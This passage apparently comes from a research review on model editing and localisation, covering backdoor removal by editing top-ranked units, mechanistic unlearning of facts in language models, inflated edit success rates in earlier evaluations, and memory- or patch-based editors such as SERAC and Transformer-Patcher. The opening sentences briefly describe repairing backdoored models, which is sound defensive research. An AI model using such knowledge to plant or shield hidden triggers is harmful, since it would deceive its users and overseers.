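Some localisation is still useful. In the backdoor tests by Sun and colleagues, changing the highest-ranked units removed the fault, while changing random units did almost nothing. For language models, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the method of localisation matters. They looked for the components that retrieve a fact instead of those that most affect the final answer. Edits to the retrieval components had fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the old fact into the model.

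Success rates also depend on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that edits worked 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations. Many earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it predicted each next word. In the same study, the methods failed badly by 1,000 consecutive edits.

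Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and trains a classifier to decide when to use them. Transformer-Patcher adds a new unit to the last layer for each mistake. Nawas and colleagues note that the added units make the model much slower and that neither method comes with a proof.
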